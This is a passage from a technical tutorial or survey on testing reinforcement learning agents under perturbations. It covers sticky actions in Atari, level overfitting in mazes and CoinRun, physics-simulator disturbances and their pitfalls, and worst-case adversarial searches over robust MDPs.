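The formula also shows that the amount of noise depends on the policy. If the agent chooses the action that was last executed, a = c and the noise has no effect. At ς = 0.25, an agent that switches to a new action every fifth step has the wrong action executed on about 7% of steps, while one that alternates between two actions at every step has the wrong action executed on 20%. Because two policies tested at the same stickiness may experience quite different amounts of noise, a tester comparing them should record how often the executed action differed from the chosen one.

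### What happened to memorised sequences

To test whether this much noise was enough, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, a program built to exploit determinism. It stores the sequences of actions and observations it has tried, and their rewards, in a tree. In a game without randomness, one attempt reveals exactly what a sequence is worth, so the Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier study with a different protocol, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

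They compared it with two algorithms that choose actions from what is on the screen. DQN uses a neural network, and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST applies a simpler formula to hand-designed image features. Each algorithm played five games for 50 million frames, once without noise and once with ς = 0.25. The table gives the average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, without → with | Sarsa(λ), without → with | DQN, without → with |
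|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without noise, the Brute had the best score in Asterix and about twice the score of either rival in Space Invaders. With noise, it came last in every game. DQN stayed within 11% of its noise-free score in every game and scored slightly higher in two. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially. This is fair as a comparison, but noise also lowered the scores of Sarsa(λ), which looks at the screen, by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

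Unlike the basic test, this experiment didn't freeze any policies. Each algorithm learned in the same version of the game in which it earned its score, because Machado and colleagues prefer to judge agents by their performance while they learn. The Brute's collapse therefore shows that it can't learn to play well in a noisy game. Noise would also disrupt a frozen sequence of actions. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the environment makes all 20 changes on time with probability 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

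Machado and colleagues describe the weaknesses of earlier methods for preventing memorisation. Some researchers started the game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, or from positions taken from human play. But the game stays deterministic after the start, so programs like the Brute still do well, and in Freeway the idle steps make no difference. Another method holds each action for a random number of frames. The agent can't react to events during those frames, but each new action still takes effect immediately, which gives it perfect reaction time. Letting the game run while the agent computes its next move is natural for robots and some online games, but the results depend on hardware speed and are hard to reproduce.

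### Memorising levels instead of sequences

An agent can use what it sees on the screen to correct its course after every disturbance and still have learned only the levels it trained on. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of memorisation in small mazes.

Each maze contains two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode. An agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps receives −1. The highest possible return is 2.1. A random seed determines the layout of each level, so the researchers could generate as many as they liked and keep some of them out of training. They trained neural-network agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on new ones. The simplest mazes, empty rooms of 9 by 9 cells, gave these average returns for the three best agents with convolutional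 networks, a type suited to images:

| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The agents have identical training scores, but their scores on new levels range from failing to perfect. To see whether noise on the training levels would have revealed this difference, Zhang and colleagues took agents trained without sticky actions and tested them on those levels with a stickiness of 0.25. The agents that failed on new levels still scored high in this test. As stickiness increased, their scores followed almost the same curve as those of agents trained on 10,000 levels, so raising it did not distinguish the two groups.

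The agent withstands the noise because a late action leaves it only a cell or so from its intended path. It has probably been there before, since its policy was partly random during training. Training ran for up to a billion steps, while ten empty rooms of 81 cells, with each of four objects either present or taken, have at most about 13,000 states. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "soft" lookup table, meaning that the agent has learned what to do in and around the places it usually visits. The same noise ruins the Brute because it only follows a sequence of actions.

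They also tested two versions of sticky actions. In the default version, the environment repeats the action the agent *proposed* at the previous step. In the alternative, it repeats the action it *executed* at the previous step. The difference is small when the repeat probability is 0.25 but very large when it is 0.99. At 0.99, if the environment repeats proposed actions, nearly every action is executed one step late, and an agent trained on only 10 tunnel mazes still collected both valuable objects in one of them. If it repeats executed actions, the average delay is 99 steps, and every agent spends most of the episode standing still. A description of the test therefore has to include the version as well as the probability.

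Random starting positions revealed overfitting in some of the agents that sticky actions had missed. When the agent trained on 10 tunnel mazes started in an unfamiliar part of a maze it had solved from the usual start, it stayed trapped in a corner until time ran out and lost points by repeatedly walking into walls. But in the empty rooms, overfitted agents still scored high with random starts, as they had with sticky actions. Random starts also failed to reveal overfitting in an agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained on 1,000 mazes in which each object's reward was positive or negative at random. Nothing the agent learned about rewards in these mazes applied to new ones, so it could only memorise which objects were good in each. But it had also learned to navigate, so it could reach the objects it remembered from anywhere.

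The jumps in a noisy transition table should work more like these random starts than like sticky actions, because they also put the agent in places it may not know. The jumps would probably have caught the agent in the corner. But the table contains only the states of one game board, so adding noise to it can't give the agent a new layout.

One limit of the maze experiment is that a wrong step usually only wastes time. In *Q\*bert* an agent can lose a life that way, so sticky actions might lower scores more in such a game. A larger drop would not necessarily identify the overfitted agents, though. In one of the recorded episodes, a late action pushed an agent trained on 10,000 levels into an object worth −1. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidents to be about equally common for all agents, so they lower scores without showing which agents have memorised their training levels.

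### New levels in CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) ran the direct test on a larger scale in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. Each level's random seed changes the positions of the platforms and obstacles, but the physics of running and jumping stays the same.

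They trained each agent for 256 million steps, on between 100 and 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. Then they froze the agents and measured the percentage of levels solved over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times, with new training levels each time. The table shows some of the averages for a small network of a kind common in Atari research and for a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
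|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve nearly all of their training levels but only two thirds of new ones. As the number of training levels rises from 100 to 4,000, the small network's score falls by 9 points on training levels and rises by 12 on new ones. Choosing among these agents by training score would therefore select the one that does worst on new levels. The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In a set of random mazes, the deeper network trained on 16,000 levels still scored 99.2% on training levels and 87.5% on new ones.

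The evidence that an agent can withstand sticky actions and still fail on new levels comes from the mazes, because Cobbe and colleagues did not apply sticky actions to their frozen agents. They did randomly replace actions during training on 500 levels, which improved scores on new levels more than several standard remedies for overfitting did. Adding noise during training can therefore help prevent memorisation, even where adding it during a test fails to reveal memorisation.

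### Current practice

These studies date from 2017 to 2019, and their main recommendations are now routine. The current Atari environments use sticky actions by default, with a stickiness of 0.25. This keeps an agent from scoring well with a fixed sequence of commands, so a good score is evidence that the agent responds to what it sees.

To test whether agents generalise, researchers hold some environments out of training. Zhang and colleagues recommended this even when the environment is already noisy, and Bono and colleagues (2025) describe generalisation benchmarks as training and testing on different subsets of tasks, levels or environments. Researchers can do a modest version of this with Atari games. Machado and colleagues added the games' alternative modes and difficulty settings to the simulator along with sticky actions, and later researchers trained agents in one mode and tested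 them in others.

A tester can also combine noise with new levels by running a frozen agent on training levels and new ones, with and without noise. In the mazes, an agent trained on 10 levels would lose almost nothing from the noise but about 2.2 points from the new levels. The maximum score is 2.1, but the drop can be larger because running out of time carries a penalty. On noisy training levels alone, this agent would score like one that had learned to solve mazes.

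## Perturbing a physics simulator: forces, changed parameters and delays

A walking robot's state consists of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so a tester can't write its transition model as a table. The model is a program that applies the laws of mechanics hundreds of times per second. A tester can change the forces the program receives, the constants it uses, the state it produces or the timing of the agent's commands. An agent that copes with one of these changes may fail badly under another.

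### One step of the simulator

Many reinforcement learning tasks run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. According to the *Simulation* page of its documentation, MuJoCo begins each step by calculating how every part of the robot accelerates, given the current state, the motor commands and any outside forces. It then advances the velocities and positions by a small amount of time. The calculation is deterministic, so any randomness in the transitions comes from the tester.

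The agent usually chooses actions less often than the simulator updates the state. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues use simulation steps of 2 milliseconds and let the agent choose an action every four steps. The control step, the time between two actions, is therefore 8 milliseconds.

A drone that can only move up and down shows where each change enters. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a set of tasks for testing robot controllers, give its equation of motion:

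vertical acceleration = T/m − g

Here T is the motors' thrust, m the drone's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The simulated drone that Glossop and colleagues tested weighs 27 grams, so it hovers at a thrust of about 0.265 newtons (N). Suppose the policy keeps outputting this thrust while the tester makes one change at a time. The wrapper in the last column is a layer of code around the environment that can alter only the actions going in and the observations and rewards coming out.

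| Change | Where it enters the step | Drone's acceleration | Is a wrapper enough for most robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward push of 0.1 N | Outside forces | −3.7 m/s² | No |
| Gravity 50% stronger | Constant g | −4.9 m/s² | No |
| Mass 50% larger | Constant m | −3.3 m/s² | No |
| Motors 20% weaker | Factor between command and thrust | −2.0 m/s² | Yes |
| More friction | Joints and points of contact | 0, as the drone touches nothing | No |
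| Process noise | Added to height and velocity after the step | 0, but the state jumps | No |
| Action delay | Queue of earlier commands | 0 while the command stays the same | Yes, in whole control steps |
| Longer control period | Number of simulation steps per command | 0 while the command stays the same | Only in whole multiples |

For this drone, a wrapper could imitate the push and the changes in gravity and mass by adjusting the thrust, because the drone can only move along the line on which its motors act. On most robots, the motors can't act directly on every part that an outside force can. For example, the cart's motor can't push directly on the pole.

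Extra gravity and extra mass both increase the drone's weight, but they affect control differently. The stronger gravity is equivalent to a steady downward force of 0.13 N, and the policy's corrections work as well as before. The larger mass also weakens every correction. An additional 0.1 N of thrust accelerates the nominal drone by 3.7 m/s² but the heavier one by only 2.5 m/s².

A tester with access to the simulator can perturb it without rewriting the physics. MuJoCo has a field for external forces, and the tester can set a force there before a step. The simulator doesn't clear this field, so a force meant as a brief push will continue until the tester sets it back to zero.

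### Specifying a perturbation in full

The statement "We pushed the robot with 60 N" leaves out most of what another tester would need to repeat the experiment. The specification in Chen and colleagues' RobustRLlib has seven fields, and the table shows their values for one of the Hopper tests, with an arbitrary seed.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the change enters the loop between agent and environment | Dynamics |
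| Factor | The quantity that changes | Force on the torso |
| Mode | How the tester constructs the change | Intermittent event |
| Magnitude | How far the quantity departs from nominal | 60 N |
| Resampling rule | When the program draws a new value | New random direction for each push |
| Schedule (optional) | When the change is active and how its strength varies | 12 control steps in every 250, or 0.1 seconds in every 2 |
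| Seed | The number that makes the random draws repeatable | 7 |

The other modes are stochastic (the value comes from a probability distribution), adversarial (the program calculates the value that counters the policy) and parametric (the tester sets a fixed value). Testers can also combine several perturbations.

Three of the Hopper tests show why the schedule matters. All of them change the actuator gear, the factor that converts a command into a force at the joint. The gear is 0.8 times nominal throughout the first test, declines from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps in the second, and cycles between 0.8 and 1.2 every 500 steps in the third. The motors are at most 20% weaker than nominal in all three, but their average strength over a 1,000-step episode is 80%, 90% and 100% of nominal, respectively.

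One perturbation can also need two resampling rules. Chen and colleagues vary the control period by adding a random extra time, redrawn at every decision. The average extra time stays fixed within each episode, at a value between 2.5 and 20 milliseconds. Some episodes therefore simulate a computer with slightly irregular timing, and others simulate one that is often late.

To compare agents at increasing difficulty, they sort the magnitudes into four levels. Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah all use the same multipliers for gravity, morphology (the build of the robot's body) and actuator gear:

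| Level | Multipliers | Change from nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | ±10% |
| Q2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | ±20% |
| Q3 | 0.7 and 1.3 | ±30% |
| Q4 | 0.6 and 1.4 | ±40% |

The two multipliers at a level do not change a parameter by the same ratio. Multiplying gravity by 0.6 divides it by 1.67, while the upper multiplier is only 1.4. When Chen and colleagues draw multipliers at random, they can sample on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are changes of equal size.

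The labels are also not comparable between tasks, so saying that an agent "survives Q2" means little without the task and the factor. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, Q1 means an actuator gear of 0.4, a larger reduction than Q4 on Hopper, and Q4 means a gear of 2.

### How often the force changes

The resampling rule can matter more than the magnitude, as with the steady and the gusty wind on the cart. For example, suppose a mass of 1 unit starts at rest and moves freely for 100 steps of 1 time unit each. In one test, the program draws a new random force at every step, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. In the other, the force is always s.

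A force F that acts during one step leaves the mass with a velocity of F from then on. If k steps remain, counting the current one, this force moves the mass by F(k − ½) before the end. The total displacement is therefore

x = Σ F_k (k − ½), for k = 1 to 100

With independent draws, the variances add up:

standard deviation of x = s √(Σ (k − ½)²) = s √333,325 ≈ 577s

With a constant force, the contributions themselves add up:

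x = s Σ (k − ½) = 5,000s

The constant force moves the mass 8.7 times as far as one standard deviation of the displacement caused by the noise. The ratio is √(3n)/2 for n steps, so it is 27 at 1,000 steps.

Noise that changes slowly falls between these extremes. If the program redraws the force every 10 steps, the standard deviation of the displacement is about 1,820s. Researchers describe such noise by its colour. White noise has no correlation from one step to the next, while red noise is strongly correlated and wanders like a random walk. *Colored Noise in PPO* uses the same kind of sum as the example, with a robot whose position is the total of its random steps, but it is concerned with exploration, where reaching distant places helps the agent learn. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) notes that white-noise perturbations cancel out over time and so rarely take a robot far from its learned behaviour.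 A tester who uses white noise will therefore mostly see how the policy behaves near states it encountered in training.

Benchmarks often let the user choose whether parameters vary per episode or per step. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers this choice for gravity and the friction between fingertip and key in a set of simulated piano-playing tasks.

### What feedback changes

Nothing corrects the drift in the example above. Suppose we add a controller that observes the displacement x and the velocity v and applies a force of −0.1x − 0.5v at each step, on top of the disturbance. The mass then comes to rest at x = 10s under the constant force, where the controller's force cancels the disturbance. Under the per-step noise, it fluctuates around x = 0 with a standard deviation of 3.3s.

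Feedback reduces both displacements enormously, but the constant force still has three times the effect. If the track ends at a distance of 9s, the constant force always drives the mass off it. Normally distributed noise of the same strength would put the mass that far out on fewer than 1% of steps. (This controller has no memory, so it can't infer the steady force and cancel it.)

A change in mass can be worse, because it alters how the system responds to the controller. If the mass is less than a quarter of its nominal value, the braking term is so strong that each correction reverses the velocity and increases the speed, so the swings grow even without a disturbance. Delay has a similar effect. The controller still works if its commands arrive one step late, but the swings grow if they arrive two steps late.

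Noise in the force can't destabilize a linear controller like the one in the example, at any noise level. Doubling the noise just doubles how far the system wanders. A tester could therefore greatly increase the per-step noise without discovering that a lighter mass or a two-step delay makes the controller fail. Enough noise can push a neural-network policy, which isn't linear, into states from which it never recovers. But such a policy can also withstand strong noise and still fail when the mass or delay changes.

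### Five waveforms and three injection sites

Glossop and colleagues ran their cart-and-pole experiments as part of an early systematic comparison of disturbances. They took the tasks from Yuan and colleagues, and their supplement adds a drone that must follow a circle with a radius of half a metre.

The comparison covers two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and two that train the agent against adversaries. RARL uses one adversary that applies disturbances, and RAP uses a population of them. The researchers disturbed the frozen policies in one of three places: the observations, the actions (as a force on the cart) or what they call the dynamics (as a force on the pole). Both forces change the response to a chosen action, so the last two sites differ only in which body is pushed.

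At each site they tried five waveforms. White noise changes at every time step. A "step" disturbance starts two time steps into the episode and then stays constant, while an impulse starts at the same moment and lasts two time steps. Sawtooth and triangle waves rise and fall repeatedly. Each score is an average over 25 episodes of at most 250 time steps.

| Waveform | Force on the pole | Force on the cart | Observations |
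|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Steady decline, similar for all four | Small loss; RAP scores highest | Small loss; PPO scores highest at high levels |
| Step | Large decline, no clear winner | PPO holds out well, SAC fails early | PPO does best, but all eventually fail |
| Impulse | Sudden failure; PPO holds out longest | Sudden failure; RAP fails first | Almost no effect |
| Sawtooth | Low scores for all | PPO does best, SAC is weak | Scores soon drop to zero |
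| Triangle | Slightly lower than sawtooth | Slightly lower than sawtooth | Scores drop even sooner |

The step disturbance did far more damage than white noise, as expected, because a constant force keeps pushing the same way while randomly redrawn forces partly cancel out. The impulses surprised the researchers, who had expected a brief push to be easier to handle than a lasting one. But a brief push can tip the pole too far for the cart to recover it. When a brief error in the observations ends, by contrast, the pole is still near where it was, and the agent sees it correctly again.

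Glossop and colleagues conclude that agents tolerate disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics, and that the two adversarial methods show no consistent advantage over the standard ones. Comparing the three kinds of disturbance needs some care because their magnitudes have no common scale. A newton applied to the cart is a different disturbance from a newton applied to the pole, and observation errors are in metres, radians and their rates of change.

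All 25 test episodes also start from the same state. If the disturbance is a fixed step and the policy is deterministic, the episodes are identical and provide no more information than one. Their average then doesn't show how the result depends on where the cart starts.

The supplement contains the clearest evidence that tolerance of per-step noise doesn't carry over to parameter shifts. It reports the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the goal state for PPO on the cart and pole, where lower is better:

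| Test condition | Error |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.215 |
| Noise in the actions, standard deviation 1 | 0.197 |
| Noise in the actions, standard deviation 3 | 0.264 |
| Random force on the pole, up to 1 | 20.1 |
| Random force on the pole, up to 3 | 25.5 |
| Pole length, pole mass and cart mass all × 1.5 | 17.6 |

Strong noise in the actions barely changes the error, but a 50% change in three parameters makes it about 80 times larger. Random forces on the pole are just as damaging as the new parameters, so the resampling rule is not the only reason for the difference. PPO tolerates noise that enters through the cart's motor, where the policy can correct it directly, but not noise elsewhere or changed parameters.

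Larger parameter changes sometimes produced smaller errors. In a separate comparison, PPO's error was 17.3 when the parameters were 1.5 times nominal and 6.9 when they were 8 times nominal, possibly because a very long pole on a heavy cart moves slowly and so has less time to stray from the goal. A tester who tries only the extremes of a range can therefore miss the most harmful values inside it. Changing the pole's length and mass together also produced smaller errors than changing only one of them.

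On the drone task, lighter drones were harder to control than heavier ones, regardless of the noise in the actions. The controller in the worked example also fails when the mass is too low, because commands that suit the nominal mass are too strong for a smaller one.

### Action noise as a stand-in for transition noise

Testers often add noise to the actions because a wrapper can do it. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, chose noise in actions and observations partly for this reason. They trained SAC agents on three simulated walking and running tasks with different amounts of each. On the two harder tasks, mild noise in the observations already impaired the agents badly, while noise in the actions caused a noticeable drop only at high levels. (These agents learned with the noise present, so the result is about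 learning rather than about frozen policies.)

Bordne and Biedenkapp warn against comparing the two noise levels directly, because the dynamics dampen action noise before it reaches the next state. To measure this, they repeatedly set the simulator to the same state, ran one step with a given action and one with a noisy copy of it, and recorded how much each observed quantity differed. The effect on the state can differ considerably from the noise's nominal strength.

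For example, a random force of 1.25 N acting on a 1 kg part for one 8-millisecond control step changes its velocity by 0.01 m/s but its position by only 0.04 millimetres. Chen and colleagues add process noise to Hopper's state with a standard deviation of 0.01 for velocities and 0.001 for positions. A typical jump in position is then 1 millimetre, 25 times the change a force produces for the same change in velocity.

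Action noise can also change the state in fewer independent ways than process noise. Hopper's observed state contains 11 numbers and its action only 3, so from any one state, action noise can vary the next state in at most three independent ways. Process noise can disturb each position and velocity separately, including those that no motor controls.

Bordne and Biedenkapp note that they used unrealistically high levels of action noise, as earlier studies had. They expect true transition noise to have a noticeable effect at lower levels, based on the results of Glossop and colleagues, but they did not test this. A good score under action noise is therefore weak evidence that an agent tolerates noise in the dynamics.

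Action noise isn't always mild, however. In the piano tasks of Xu and colleagues, errors in the actions and in the hands' starting pose lowered PPO's scores most, while changes to gravity and contact friction were generally less disruptive. Actions in these tasks set target positions for the joints rather than forces, so an error can send a finger towards the wrong key. On the cart, an error only adds a small push that the next action can offset.

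### Invalid tests

Some perturbations produce test results that have little to do with the agent. The simplest case is when the perturbed physics is impossible. If a tester adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 kg to the mass of a 0.1 kg pole, about 2% of the poles have negative mass. Drawing multipliers on a logarithmic scale keeps every mass positive, but it can still produce impossible combinations of parameters. The drone's moment of inertia, its resistance to turning, is a separate parameter from its mass. If the tester draws the two independently, a light drone can get more inertia than it would have with all its mass at the tips of its arms.

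Friction can go wrong in the same way. Surfaces that are already sliding normally resist motion no more than surfaces at rest. Yet in a drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues train some agents with a handle whose friction coefficient is 1.0 to 1.25 at rest and 1.25 to 1.5 when sliding. (Their test conditions for the handle use equal values.)

Extreme parameters can also make the simulation numerically unstable. MuJoCo automatically resets the simulation when a value becomes invalid or too large. A tester who doesn't check for these resets may record that a robot recovered from a violent disturbance when the simulator had put it back in its starting pose.

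Clipping can remove noise without warning. Suppose commands must lie between −1 and 1, the policy outputs 1, and the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before clipping. Half of the draws have no effect, and the rest reduce the command. The average command is 0.96, so the test mostly simulates a motor that is 4% weaker. If the policy outputs 1.5, almost all the noise disappears. Chen and colleagues record whether each disturbance comes before or after clipping, and their main action-noise tests add it after. The simulator may still clip the command again, so the tester should log the command that the motors receive.

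Short time steps can also shrink noise. Yuan and colleagues' simulator calculates the physics 1,000 times per second. If the agent acts 50 times per second and the tester redraws a random force at every physics step, each action period contains 20 independent draws. These partly cancel, so their effect on the velocity is √20 (about 4.5) times smaller than that of a single draw held for the whole period. To keep the effect constant as the step length h shrinks, the tester has to increase the standard deviation of the force in proportion to 1/√h.

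Rounding causes a related problem for delays. A buffer that stores one command per 8-millisecond control step can't represent a delay of 3 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues avoid this for delayed observations by interpolating between recorded values, but when they lengthen the control period, they round it to whole simulation steps. With Hopper's timing and an average extra time of 2.5 milliseconds, about a third of the decisions would have less than 1 millisecond added, which rounding would remove. Delays measured in control steps are also hard to compare between robots because one step is 8 milliseconds on Hopper but 20 on the humanoid robot in the same library.

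Finally, the perturbation may make the task unsolvable for any policy, as when the wind is stronger than the cart's motor. Wide ranges make this likely, especially when several parameters vary at once. One of Chen and colleagues' tests, on a robot arm that pushes an object, multiplies the mass of the arm's links by a factor between 0.03 and 32 and the actuator gear by a factor between 0.18 and 5.7. With the heaviest links and the smallest gear multiplier, the same command accelerates the links at about 1/180 of the nominal rate, and the episode lasts only 100 steps.

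A perturbation can lower the best achievable score even when the task remains solvable. Bordne and Biedenkapp point out that noise reduces the score any method can reach, so they compare each result with the best one at the same noise level. A tester can make a similar comparison by training a new agent in the perturbed environment. If the new agent does well, the task is solvable and the frozen policy failed because it couldn't handle the perturbation. If the new agent also fails, the task may be impossible, or the agent may not have learned it.

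## Searching for the worst perturbation instead of drawing one at random

In the tests described so far, the tester chooses the perturbation in advance or draws it at random. A tester can also search for the perturbation that lowers the frozen policy's return the most. Such a search can find failures that random draws would almost never produce, but it can return perturbations that no real machine would encounter.

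### The worst case over a set

The theory behind these searches is the robust Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973, but its standard form comes from two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The policy's score is its lowest expected return over an uncertainty set U:

J_worst(π) = min over P′ in U of J(π, P′)

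Even for a frozen policy, this minimum can be very hard to compute. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network contains a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The agent earns a reward only at its starting node, so the adversary tries to delay its return for as long as possible. The adversary can't trap the agent elsewhere, because the set of allowed perturbations requires the total probability entering each node to equal the total leaving it. The longest possible delay is a round trip through all the other nodes, so finding the worst case would show whether such a trip exists.

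The problem is hard because the adversary's choice in one state restricts its choices in others. With a rectangular set, the adversary picks the transition probabilities independently in each state (in the 2005 version, for each state and action). Its task is then an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve. The states are the same as the agent's, an action is a choice of transition probabilities, and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

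Physical parameters rarely fit the assumption. A pole, for example, has the same length at every angle. Suppose an agent must cross two bridges in a steady wind. An east wind blows it off the first bridge with probability 0.1 and is harmless on the second. A west wind does the reverse. Whichever wind blows, the agent arrives with probability 0.9. A rectangular set lets the adversary use the east wind on the first bridge and the west wind on the second, which lowers the probability to 0.81. Treating linked transitions as separate can make the worst-case score too low, but never too high. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies sets between the extremes of all states sharing parameters and none sharing them.

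### One worst-case backup by hand

One simple rectangular set lets the adversary send a share ε of the probability to any state. (He and colleagues cite earlier work on such sets under the name "R-contamination".) The value equation becomes

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r + γ(1 − ε) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + γε v_min]

where v_min is the lowest value of any state. If the tester spreads the same share uniformly, the average value of all states replaces v_min.

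Suppose there are ten states, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Nine states have a value of 90, and one, a pit, has a value of 0. Under the policy, the agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with a value of 90.

| Where the share ε goes | Calculation | Value before the step |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (nominal) | 1 + 0.9 × 90 | 82.0 |
| All states equally | 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 81) | 81.2 |
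| The pit | 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0) | 73.9 |

The loss is 8.1 in the worst case and 0.81 under the uniform spread. With 1,000 states and still only one pit, the loss under the uniform spread would fall to 0.008, but the worst-case loss would still be 8.1. Making pits rarer reduces the loss under random noise but doesn't change the worst-case loss as long as one pit exists.

A program finds the full worst-case values by repeating this step for every state until the values converge. Grand-Clément shows that each sweep over the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

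This set also has a weakness as a test. If no reward is negative and the pit is permanent, v_min is 0 and the last term disappears. The equation then becomes the ordinary value equation with a discount factor of γ(1 − ε) instead of γ, so the tester could compute the worst-case score from undisturbed episodes by discounting later rewards more heavily. The policy's ability to recover from a disturbance doesn't affect the score, because the adversary always picks the disturbance from which no policy can recover.

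### Four practical searches

For a robot with continuous states, testers have to search for the worst disturbance by trying different ones. Apart from sampling error, the return under any disturbance they find is at least as high as the return under the true worst one. A search can therefore prove that a policy is weak, but it can't prove that the policy is strong, because it may have missed a worse disturbance.

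In a grid search, the tester runs the policy at every combination of chosen values for a few physical parameters and takes the lowest average return. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) mapped returns this way over combinations of mass and friction for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The method needs only a simulator with adjustable parameters, but ten values for each of six parameters make a million combinations. It also misses bad values between grid points, changes during an episode, and any parameters the tester didn't vary.

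The minimum of many noisy averages also tends to underestimate the true minimum. If a policy's true return is 1,000 at all of 100 grid points and each estimate has a standard error of 50, the lowest estimate will be about 875. Re-estimating the return at the apparent worst point with new episodes removes this bias.

Pinto and colleagues introduced RARL mainly as a training method, but they also used an adversary to test agents. They froze the agent's policy and trained a new adversary against it. The adversary observes the state and applies forces of limited strength at chosen points (the pole, or Hopper's foot). Its reward is the negative of the agent's. Because the agent no longer changes, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary.

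The forces the adversary learned for the cart and pole make sense. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary increased the lean. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the agent could have corrected for it by slowing down.

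This search requires training a separate adversary for each policy, and the adversary may learn badly. A policy can then look robust because its adversary was weak, so it makes sense to train several adversaries and report the result from the most harmful one. The search is also limited by where the adversary can apply force. Pinto and colleagues argue that modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, higher friction acts like an extra force opposing motion at the points of contact. An adversary can imitate such an error only if it can push hard enough in the right places.

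Random noise may not reveal the same weaknesses as a trained adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested policies under random action noise and against adversaries trained to defeat each policy. RARL held up relatively well under the noise, while the paper's own method, which trains against a group of adversaries, performed well against the adversaries trained to defeat it.

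Tessler and colleagues define two ways for an adversary to interfere with an agent's actions. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the other, the environment always executes a blend of the two, (1 − α) times the agent's action plus α times the adversary's. If commands run from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1, the adversary can reduce a full push of 1 to 0.8. They compare blending to a constant force, such as the effect of extra weight.

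The replacement version is provably a special case of a rectangular robust Markov decision process, so in a small environment a program can compute the worst case exactly. If one of four actions is fatal and the agent avoids it, random replacement at α = 0.1 executes it on 2.5% of steps, while the adversary executes it on 10%. The tester only needs to choose α and have access to the action channel. But the search misses any change in the dynamics that no action can cause. Under replacement, the adversary also can't wait for a critical moment, because it acts at random times.

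**Moving the next state.** In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the simulator take its normal step, then replaced the next state with the nearby one that had the lowest estimated value. They tested HalfCheetah policies trained on recorded data, most of it from a robot with a nearly locked thigh joint. At the largest perturbation scale, 0.2, their own method's score fell by 37.9%, and the scores of two earlier methods fell by 73.6% and 84.0%.

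The tester must be able to set the simulator's state and needs a value estimate, which may be wrong. If the estimate comes from the agent under test, an agent with poor estimates will face a weaker attack and may look more robust.

The search is also short-sighted. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), who use a similar search to help an agent plan in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that it minimises the value in the nominal environment, which assumes that no further attacks will follow. They expect this value to agree with the value under further attacks where it matters most, since a state in which a robot is falling beyond recovery has a low value either way.

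The nearby-state search generally covers only some of the transition models within a certain average distance of the nominal one, although Qiao and colleagues present it as equivalent to a worst case over all of them. For example, a limit of 0.1 on the average distance also allows an adversary to leave the next state unchanged 99% of the time and move it by 10 units the other 1%, but the nearby-state search never tries such rare, long jumps.

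### A failure that occurs once in 110,000 episodes

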